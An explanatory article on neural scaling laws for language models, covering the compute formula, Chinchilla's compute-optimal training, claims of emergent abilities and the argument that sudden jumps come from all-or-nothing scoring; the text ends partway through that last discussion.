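# Scaling laws for computation: how general they are, and whether they produce unexpected jumps in AI ability

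## What a scaling law is, and what is claimed for it

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers have fitted such formulas to networks for images, video and audio as well as text, but most of the work concerns language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. The formulas are useful because a developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and estimate from it how well a far more expensive model will perform.

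Some people go beyond these measurements and claim that the same regularity appears in nearly every architecture (the internal design of a network) and nearly every kind of task, and that steady growth in computation brings abilities nobody forecast. Few people doubt that loss falls smoothly in well-run experiments. Most of the disagreement is about these wider claims.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

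A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its training text is a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss measures the model's prediction error, so lower is better. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so the loss is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Most scaling plots show the average loss over a large body of text.

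Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study from OpenAI that made the subject prominent, gave an estimate that researchers still use. Running a model over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with N parameters and D training tokens

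C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations. The formula is approximate, and researchers disagree about which parameters to count. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable scaling law from each, so the choice seems to matter less than the long argument over it suggests.

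The same amount of compute, C, can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) lists ratios of about 1.7 training tokens per parameter for GPT-3, near 20 for a later common benchmark, and about 1,875 for Meta's smallest Llama 3 model. Developers accept such a high ratio because a small model is cheaper to run. A scaling law stated only in terms of compute therefore assumes a rule for dividing it between model size and training text, usually the division that gives the lowest loss for a given C.

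### The standard formula

With such a rule in place, the law usually takes the form

L = L0 + a·C^(-b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and L0 is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, identify L0 with the entropy of the text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. For example, many continuations are reasonable after the words "She was born in", and no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The remainder, a·C^(-b), is the reducible loss, and scaling shrinks only this part. A quantity of the form a·x^(-b) follows a power law. The exponent b sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows, and the coefficient a sets its level.

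This formula comes out of a longer one, in which model size and data each contribute their own shortfall:

L = L0 + A·N^(-α) + B·D^(-β)

On a fixed compute budget, more parameters (N) mean fewer tokens (D), and at the best split a small shift either way does not lower the loss. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) substitutes this split into the loss formula and obtains b = αβ/(α+β). Liu and Gore argue that α and β are both 1/3. The best N and D then each grow as the square root of compute, so b = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. They found that this exponent agrees well with published losses from two model families, Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) and the later Farseer.

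Even at that rate, returns diminish steeply. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/b) times the compute. That is 64 times if b is 1/6, 1,024 times if b is 0.1, and about 60,000 times if b is 0.063, the value Lu uses for an illustration. The coefficient a also matters. If b is 1/6, a better training method that halves a cuts the reducible loss as much as a 64-fold increase in compute.

As an illustration, suppose that L0 is 1.7, which Kaplan and colleagues suggested as a very rough guess, and that a model has a loss of 2.1. If b is 1/6, using 64 times as much compute lowers the loss to 1.9, and another 64-fold increase lowers it to 1.8. The first increase raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token from about 12% to about 15%. We can't tell from the loss alone whether a change like that is trivial or important.

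Scaling plots nearly always have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Subtracting L0 from both sides of the formula and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L0) = log a − b·log C

which is a straight line with slope −b. Without the subtraction the line bends, and flattens out as the loss approaches L0. Its steepness at any point is b multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, so an exponent of 1/6 looks like 0.05 wherever the reducible part makes up 30% of the total.

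Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law, without the constant L0, and reported an exponent of 0.050 for compute. Later studies added the constant because it improved the fit, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024). In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), including or omitting the constant changed the exponent almost twofold in fits of loss against model size for six models from the openly released Pythia series. Nobody has measured L0 independently, so researchers have to estimate it from the same data points as a and b, and an error in one of the three causes errors in the others.

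The straight line also holds only over a limited range. Zhao and Ren describe a plateau at the start, where a model with very little data does no better than a best guess, then the power law, then the floor at L0. An exponent describes one family of models over the measured range, and any error in the exponent causes a larger error in the forecast the further the forecast extends beyond that range.

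A scaling law describes the best result that a training recipe can reach at each scale, so not every training run falls on the curve. Lourie and colleagues fitted their curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of 67 to 134 million, and kept a size of 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training begins, such as how large a step to take at each update. They found an accurate law when they used 256 combinations per size, but no visible law when they used only four.

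### What the loss leaves out

People usually want to know whether a model can add numbers, write a working program or answer a legal question, rather than just its average loss. Researchers call a test of such an ability a downstream task. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observe in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that the probability a model gives those tokens rises from one in a thousand to nearly one. The model goes from useless at addition to reliable, but its average loss falls by only about 0.000007, which is too small to show on a scaling plot.

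Kaplan and colleagues recognized the difficulty from the start. They compared the loss to the overall growth of an economy, which is smooth but doesn't show which inventions produced it.

A model's loss is a fair guide to its average performance across tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with several methods of stretching a limited supply of text, and their average accuracy on five tasks falls on a single curve when plotted against loss. For harder tests of mathematics, trivia and programming, where small models score close to chance, the study replaces accuracy with the model's loss on the correct answer, so that part of the result relates one kind of loss to another. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports some exceptions. It examines five groups of models, and the models within each group differ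 only in the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. Models with lower loss tended to have better reasoning scores after further training, but in three of the groups some scored worse than models with higher loss.

Lourie and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, go further and treat models with equal loss as having equal abilities, provided that they were trained on the same data. If that is right, a researcher can infer one model's abilities from those of another at the same loss. But developers build larger models to reach losses that no earlier model has reached, so there is no earlier model to compare them with. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence can hold even for abilities that are hard to know in advance.

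### Breadth and surprise

Because a model's loss is different from its performance on tasks, the popular claim can combine a predictable law for loss with unexpected jumps in task performance. These two parts need separate treatment because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The claim of breadth is that the same regularity holds nearly everywhere. Lu calls the laws "surprisingly portable" across changes in architecture, in numerical precision and in how much of a network is active at once. Lu's explanation is that C is an abstraction, which counts the work a model implies regardless of the chips and shortcuts used to do it. Lu is interpreting other people's fits and presents no new measurements. Kaplan and colleagues were more guarded about their own results, and wrote that they did not know which of them depended on the structure of language and which were universal. The strength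 of the claim also depends on what has to stay the same (the shape of the formula, the exponent, or the actual numbers), and writers use "universal" for more than one of these.

Surprise is the claim that scale brings new abilities that nobody forecast. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, called it paradoxical that a model's loss is predictable but its abilities are not. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance.

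Scaling laws could be general without producing unexpected jumps in ability, and the reverse is also possible. A single law could describe the loss of every architecture while performance on every task improved predictably. New abilities could still appear unexpectedly if each architecture followed its own curve.

### Sharp rises and unforeseen ones

The surprise half combines two ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, named them sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go instantly from absent to present, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand at what scale it would appear. Both were plainly part of what Wei and colleagues meant, but their one-line definition mentions neither, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer. "Jump" is best kept for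 sharpness, meaning a steep rise in measured performance over a small increase in scale, whether or not anyone forecast it.

Three-digit addition is the stock example of a sudden jump in ability. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. The rise looks sharp, but it is hard to say how sharp because GPT-3 came in no size between the last two. CSET notes that accuracy on each individual digit improved smoothly with scale, and that researchers could calculate the sudden rise in the three-digit score from it. However, they devised this finer measure only after the jump had been seen. If someone had tracked it from the start, the jump would not have been a surprise, though it would have been just as sharp.

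Progress can also surprise people without a jump in any curve. In 2021, forecasters in a real-money competition run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later. (Their forecasts in 2022 for the following year were much better.) A steady climb is enough to cause such an error if it is steeper than people expected, and the model need not be larger. Asking a model to think step by step can greatly improve its mathematics with no further training.

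The distinction matters because people can prepare for a dangerous ability that will appear suddenly at a known scale, and they can notice an unforeseen one that develops slowly while it is still weak. They can do neither when an ability is both sudden and unforeseen. People often present evidence that an ability appeared suddenly as if it also showed that the ability was unforeseen.

Four views of the wider claim have serious arguments behind them. The first is that more computation steadily lowers loss and occasionally produces an ability that smaller models showed no sign of. The second, held by Schaeffer and colleagues, is that the models improve smoothly and the jumps come from threshold metrics, which count only fully correct answers. The third is that the jumps are real but small and very numerous, so that a model learns each of many separate skills suddenly and the smooth loss is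 their combined effect. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) presents a similar idea, breaking the reducible loss down into contributions from many independent patterns. The fourth is that scaling laws are local fits that a change of set-up can upset. In support of this view, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports a close fit to a linear scaling trend in only 39% of the downstream cases examined.

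## The view that more computation brings steady gains and new abilities

Supporters of this view believe that growth in computation has driven most of the progress in AI. Their case combines an interpretation of AI's history, a guess about why scale works, measurements made between 2017 and 2022, and a list of abilities that large models have and small ones lack.

### The lesson Sutton drew from history

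Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin". This is mainly because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computer they have now. On a fixed computer, about the only way to improve a program is to add more human expertise, which works only for a while. Meanwhile, far more computation becomes available, and somebody succeeds with a simpler method that can use it.

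Sutton gave four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

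The essay contains no measurements and mentions no cases where more computation failed. People also sometimes cite it for more than it claims. Sutton was writing about which kind of method works best in the long run, which doesn't imply that progress is smooth or that it brings surprises. He also didn't think architecture is irrelevant. He noted that vision networks still use convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image), which is a design people had to invent.

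### Why hard, varied data might force general learning

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern, turned this lesson into a forecast in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern contrasted this with a weak version, attributed to DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers still have to invent the components of a mind one by one.

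The essay also proposes a mechanism, in which a large network contains an enormous number of possible sub-models, each predicting the text in a different way. Training first finds the ones that are quickest to learn, which memorize examples or pick up superficial patterns. On a small or uniform dataset, it may never get beyond them.

Addition is an example of how this could change. Gwern guessed that a general procedure for adding takes up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of memorized sums. While the training text contains fewer sums than that, memorizing them takes less space. Text from across the internet contains far more, and at some point the general procedure becomes the most compact way to predict them all. Gwern thought the switch might be abrupt.

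The same reasoning applies to learning itself. When text contains many small tasks that differ slightly, it is easier to learn how to pick up a new task from its context than to learn every task separately. Gwern therefore expected hard and varied data to produce general abilities that easy data does not. In one piece of evidence from video games, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had not trained on.

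Gwern then connected the mechanism to the loss, measured here in bits per character of text. A model that guesses at random has a loss of roughly 8. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to between 3 and 4, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7. The difference in loss between a good model and a person is therefore small, but it includes knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt and remembering which characters in a story are dead. Gwern summarized this as "The last bits are deepest." For example, in a sentence about a woman named Janelle, always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

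The argument makes a convincing case that a model that predicted text as well as a person in every situation would need most of what we mean by understanding. It is much weaker on whether training can produce such a model, and Gwern admitted that it had always felt "too much like a magic trick". Reaching that accuracy might take more text than exists, or a network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that these obstacles were not fatal, so the hypothesis depends heavily on what researchers had measured.

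### The measurements, 2017 to 2022

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu made the first broad survey of scaling in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of processor time. They cut large datasets for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition into subsets that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model at each size. In all four domains, error followed a power law as the data grew, but it fell at very different rates. Doubling the data cut the error by about 19% in image classification and by only about 4.5% in predicting words. Existing theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35.

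Their most influential finding was that better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, which means they changed the coefficient in the standard formula but not the exponent. Two quite different designs of recurrent network (a network that reads text one item at a time), for example, had almost exactly the same exponent for predicting words. The exponent depended on the problem and on how it was scored. For the same image networks, it was 0.309 when only the top guess counted and 0.488 when any of the top five did.

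Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements from data to model size and compute. They mainly used the transformer, the architecture of GPT-3 and most later language models, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, while a 40-fold change in the ratio of the network's width to its depth changed the loss by only a few percent. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell at the same pace.

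They also found that their formulas would contradict each other at a large enough scale, where the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 9 × 10^23 operations, nearly three times the training compute of GPT-3, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that the laws had to break down at or before that point.

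Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned images, and computer-generated mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. The reducible loss followed a power law for each type of data.

| Study | What the researchers increased | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Data | Image classification 0.309; speech 0.299; translation 0.128; text by character 0.094; text by word 0.066 |
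| Kaplan and colleagues | Data | Text 0.095 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters | Text 0.076 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Compute | Text 0.050 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Compute | Images 0.19, 0.16 and 0.10 (at 8, 16 and 32 pixels across); mathematics 0.17; video 0.14 |

The exponents are not all comparable, because Kaplan and colleagues left out the constant for irreducible loss, while Henighan and colleagues included it for everything except text. But the three image exponents can be compared, since they come from the same laboratory, architecture and pictures, and the exponent nearly halves as the resolution increases. These studies are therefore much stronger evidence that loss follows a power law across different kinds of data than that it falls at the same rate in each.

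Henighan and colleagues report one side result that fits Gwern's argument that the last bits matter most, and another that fits it less well. When they retrained their image models to recognize objects, object recognition kept improving with model size even where the original loss had almost reached its floor. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but only as much as their performance on the training problems implied. Size made no difference beyond that.

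The best model size for a given amount of compute seemed to follow the same rule in every domain. It grew roughly as the 0.7 power of compute, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. This implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use most of it for a bigger model and little for more data.

For text, at least, this turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

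- They followed models of fixed size through training and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the bottom of each curve. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted the formula L = L0 + A·N^(-α) + B·D^(-β) to all the results and solved for the best N. The exponent was 0.46.

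With ten times the compute, a developer should make both the model and the dataset about three times larger. The older rule recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger.

The formula explains the familiar constant ratio of tokens to parameters. At the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), so their ratio, D/N, grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, that exponent is zero and the ratio is the same at every scale. Its value depends on the coefficients A and B, so the usual figure of 20 is not fundamental. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that when both exponents are about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which reconstructed part of the original data to check the third method, cites a finding that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality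 text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses 20 to sort models into undertrained and overtrained.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how much a model adjusts at each step. Researchers normally reduce it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and took their results for small amounts of data from partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted the estimate of the best split. Many of the models in the earlier study were also very small.

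DeepMind then tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its score of 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, was more than 7 points higher.

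This was a success for forecasting from small models, but it complicates the simple version of the view, because two models with equal compute turned out very different. It also gives reason to doubt that scaling exponents are universal. An exponent of about 0.7 had appeared in text, images, video and mathematics, but for text it was partly a product of how the experimenters set up their runs. Agreement across domains is weaker evidence of universality when the same group used similar methods in all of them.

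### Abilities that came with size

The measurements so far are about loss. The evidence for unexpected abilities begins with GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, researchers usually got a language model to do a task by training it further on thousands of examples. OpenAI instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model reads before it answers. In this method, called few-shot learning, the model has to pick up the task from context, without any change to its parameters.

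Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 tests, performance rose steadily with size when the models were given no examples, and rose faster when they were given several. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest model got 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which was higher than earlier systems with task-specific training had scored. The model still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

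*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that few-shot learning had come from size alone, and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. But few-shot learning is a less clear case of an unforeseen jump than its reputation suggests. Brown and colleagues had thought it plausible that the ability would grow with scale, and built GPT-3 partly to find out. They also described the improvement on most tasks as relatively smooth. Nobody had forecast how large the improvement would be or which tasks it would reach.

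Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that predictable loss encourages investment, since a company can estimate a larger model's average performance before paying for it. They also gave two examples of abrupt improvement besides three-digit addition. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's programming models improved very slowly up to 68 billion parameters, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when the size doubled.

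Neither example is decisive. Gopher had no version between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger model used about 43 times as much compute, so steady improvement would have produced the same two results. The gap between the programming models is much smaller, but so is the improvement.

Ganguli and colleagues described another kind of surprise, which doesn't require a jump in ability. Because a language model accepts any text as input, an ability it already has can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything.

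The longest list of cases is from Wei and colleagues. To find emergent abilities, they looked for tasks on which models score close to random guessing up to some scale and well above it afterwards. Three examples show the range:

- Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers rises at about 2 × 10^22 operations in GPT-3 (13 billion parameters).
- MMLU rises at about 3 × 10^23 operations in GPT-3 (175 billion parameters).
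- Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, rises at 2.5 × 10^24 operations in Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters).

Word in Context is probably the best single case for the view. Even the largest version of GPT-3 failed at it. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later got above-random results with the same general kind of model as GPT-3, using about eight times as much compute. This fits Sutton's lesson, since more computation was enough to overcome what experts had suspected was a flaw in the design.

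Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many researchers, by how performance changed with scale. They listed 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improve smoothly, and 45 on which no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups. Two of the authors sorted the tasks by hand, without a numerical cut-off for "near-random", and they acknowledged that the label is partly subjective. They also listed 13 techniques that help only above a certain size. For example, writing out intermediate steps before an answer improved results on mathematical word problems only at about 10^23 operations or more.

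These thresholds vary between models. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before they could do the same arithmetic. Training a model to follow instructions first seemed to work only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behavior from a model of 11 billion. Wei and colleagues also anticipated the objection that the jumps come from threshold metrics. They argued that scoring couldn't be the whole explanation, because some jumps remained on multiple-choice tests and under scores that gave partial credit.

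### From past surprises to future ones

Loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute, and as it fell, models gained abilities that nobody had named in advance. The forecast extrapolates from this pattern: developers will keep adding compute, so loss will keep falling and more such abilities will follow. Gwern was much more confident of this than Wei and colleagues, who cautiously posed it as a question raised by their results and called the tasks that no model could yet do "prime candidates for future emergence".

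Wei and colleagues' lists of emergent tasks allow a rough test of this view. Of the 67 emergent BIG-Bench tasks, 25 first emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 with PaLM, whose largest version used about eight times the compute of GPT-3. A prediction after GPT-3 that the next increase in compute would bring more new abilities would therefore have been correct. But 14 of those 42 tasks emerged in a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM that used slightly less compute than GPT-3, so at least a third of the new abilities can be explained without more computation. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

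The loss curve doesn't show which ability will come, or when, and this is the weak step in the argument. Because loss is an average, a model could lower it by the same amount by learning a million more facts, or by learning fewer facts and some arithmetic. The scaling law would fit equally well in both cases. A more precise exponent wouldn't fix this, because the gap is in the logic.

In an essay, Gwern extrapolates the curve for GPT-3 and estimates that a thousand times the compute would lower its loss from 1.73 to 1.24. Gwern did not know what abilities this would bring, and knew of no one who did. By December 2020, Gwern added, almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities would appear at which size.

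Gwern tried to use the past as a guide, reasoning that GPT-3 had gained so much from halving GPT-2's loss, but that compares a GPT-2 figure in bits with a GPT-3 figure in natural-log units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. This smaller drop makes the new abilities more surprising and the loss a poorer guide to them, since a modest change was enough to produce the differences that struck Gwern.

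Wei and colleagues also checked whether emergent tasks had anything in common and found no clear trend. They had expected arithmetic and mathematics to have a high share of emergent tasks, because the best-known early examples were sums, but the share was relatively low.

The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify an ability or a date. In a collection of 210 tests, scores on some will probably rise late and steeply, and almost any new ability can count as unforeseen if nobody tried to predict it. Past surprises are a reason to expect more, but they don't show that such surprises are unforeseeable in principle.

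### How its holders put the view now

Some recent restatements of this view are more modest. Lu (2026) defends the breadth of scaling laws by explaining why they carry over between architectures, but says little about unexpected jumps in ability. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) reprinted Sutton's essay, commented that computation plus general methods "keeps winning", and asked which problems this holds for.

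Gwern's version of this view has grown to cover more than larger language models. In the 2020 essay, Gwern imagined models a hundred times the size of GPT-3 that learn from text, video and robotics data and also train by trial and reward on thousands of tasks. An October 2025 editor's note calls this roughly right.

In May 2022, Gwern made a series of predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and later added comments on how they had turned out. Gwern expected scale to make the largest vision models robust against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them. In 2025 Gwern called this "not yet proven" and added that researchers had abandoned the line of work. Gwern also expected scale to enable models to keep learning after their initial training, and now considers this well supported by research but not used in practice. Gwern rates one prediction as the most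 important mistake, which was that the large firms would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their systems directly, as ChatGPT allowed six months later.

Gwern guessed more successfully that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, and the mathematical results of 2026 have borne this out. Gwern's reasons were that models had become good at programming, could write out their reasoning, were already solving a growing share of formal proofs, and had solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The guess did not come from a loss curve, but someone watching performance on the task itself could foresee this specific ability, at least roughly.

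## The view that the jumps come from how performance is scored

Almost every jump on Wei and colleagues' list comes from a test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models get steadily better at choosing each token of an answer, and that all-or-nothing scoring makes this improvement look sudden. Their paper was influential and won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

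### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden rise

Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Turning this around,

p = e^(−loss)

so p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has k tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If the model's chance of getting one token right does not depend on how it did on the others, then

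chance of a fully correct answer = p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its all-or-nothing score rises by only 11 points. As p goes from 0.8 to 0.99, it makes about two fewer mistakes and the score rises by 79 points. Judging by the last column alone, the model seems to have learned the task suddenly, even though the number of wrong tokens fell most at the start. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows the same result for answers with several fields, such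 as a form.

Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the argument with a power law. If the loss per token is a·N^(−b) for a model with N parameters, the all-or-nothing score is

e^(−k·a·N^(−b))

In this formula, a tenfold longer answer has the same effect as a tenfold higher loss. On a logarithmic axis for model size, the longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper, since the steepness depends on b. The rise looks more sudden for long answers because more of the small models are on the flat part of the curve.

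On three-digit addition, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. For the formula to fit this rise, the loss on the digits of the answer must have fallen about 11-fold, so b must be about 0.93. The same curve gives an accuracy of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, consistent with the reported figure of less than 1%. One smooth curve can therefore fit all the published numbers, but there are so few that this is a weak test.

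But an exponent of 0.93 is much larger than the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for the average loss, which would have fallen by only about 18% over the same range. So the explanation works only if the loss on these tokens falls smoothly and much faster than the average. The scaling law for average loss doesn't guarantee either.

### Tests too small to register early success

The second cause Schaeffer and colleagues give is that a test with few questions can't measure a low success rate. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with p = 0.5 in the table succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it has roughly a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero. On a graph it then looks the same as a model with no ability at the task. Counting individual tokens helps here too, because 100 answers of ten tokens provide a thousand observations. A third cause is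 a shortage of large models, which leaves a wide gap on the graph just where the score rises.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured very low success rates without changing what counts as success. They let a model attempt the same question up to 100,000 times and recorded how many attempts it needed. Their models ranged from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On a programming test, a test about dates, and a BIG-Bench task that involves guessing film titles from emoji, small models that would normally score zero had success rates as low as one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. When plotted on axes that turn the formula above into a straight line, the measurements on all three tasks fell close to a straight line.

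Hu and colleagues then used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how the 2.4-billion model would do. They predicted a success rate of 5.99% on the programming test, which matched the measured rate. This was the best of four predictions, and the worst was off by about a fifth. The 2.4-billion model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used in the fit, and it succeeded in only 6% of attempts at programming and about 0.3% on the other two tasks. The experiment supports the claim that small models improve before anyone notices, but none of the models was large enough to show whether the line continues through the steep part of the curve.

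### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k implies.

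These results fit the explanation well, but they cover only two kinds of arithmetic and four models. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so nobody knows how models between those sizes would have performed.

The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. To find jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had labeled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two metrics. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

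The 92% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends on how many tasks use those two metrics. If most BIG-Bench tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The p^k explanation also doesn't fit multiple-choice questions, since the model chooses a single option. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. But a test averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if many questions pass that point at about the same model size.

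Schaeffer and colleagues took some multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed jumps and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is a continuous metric that adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better.

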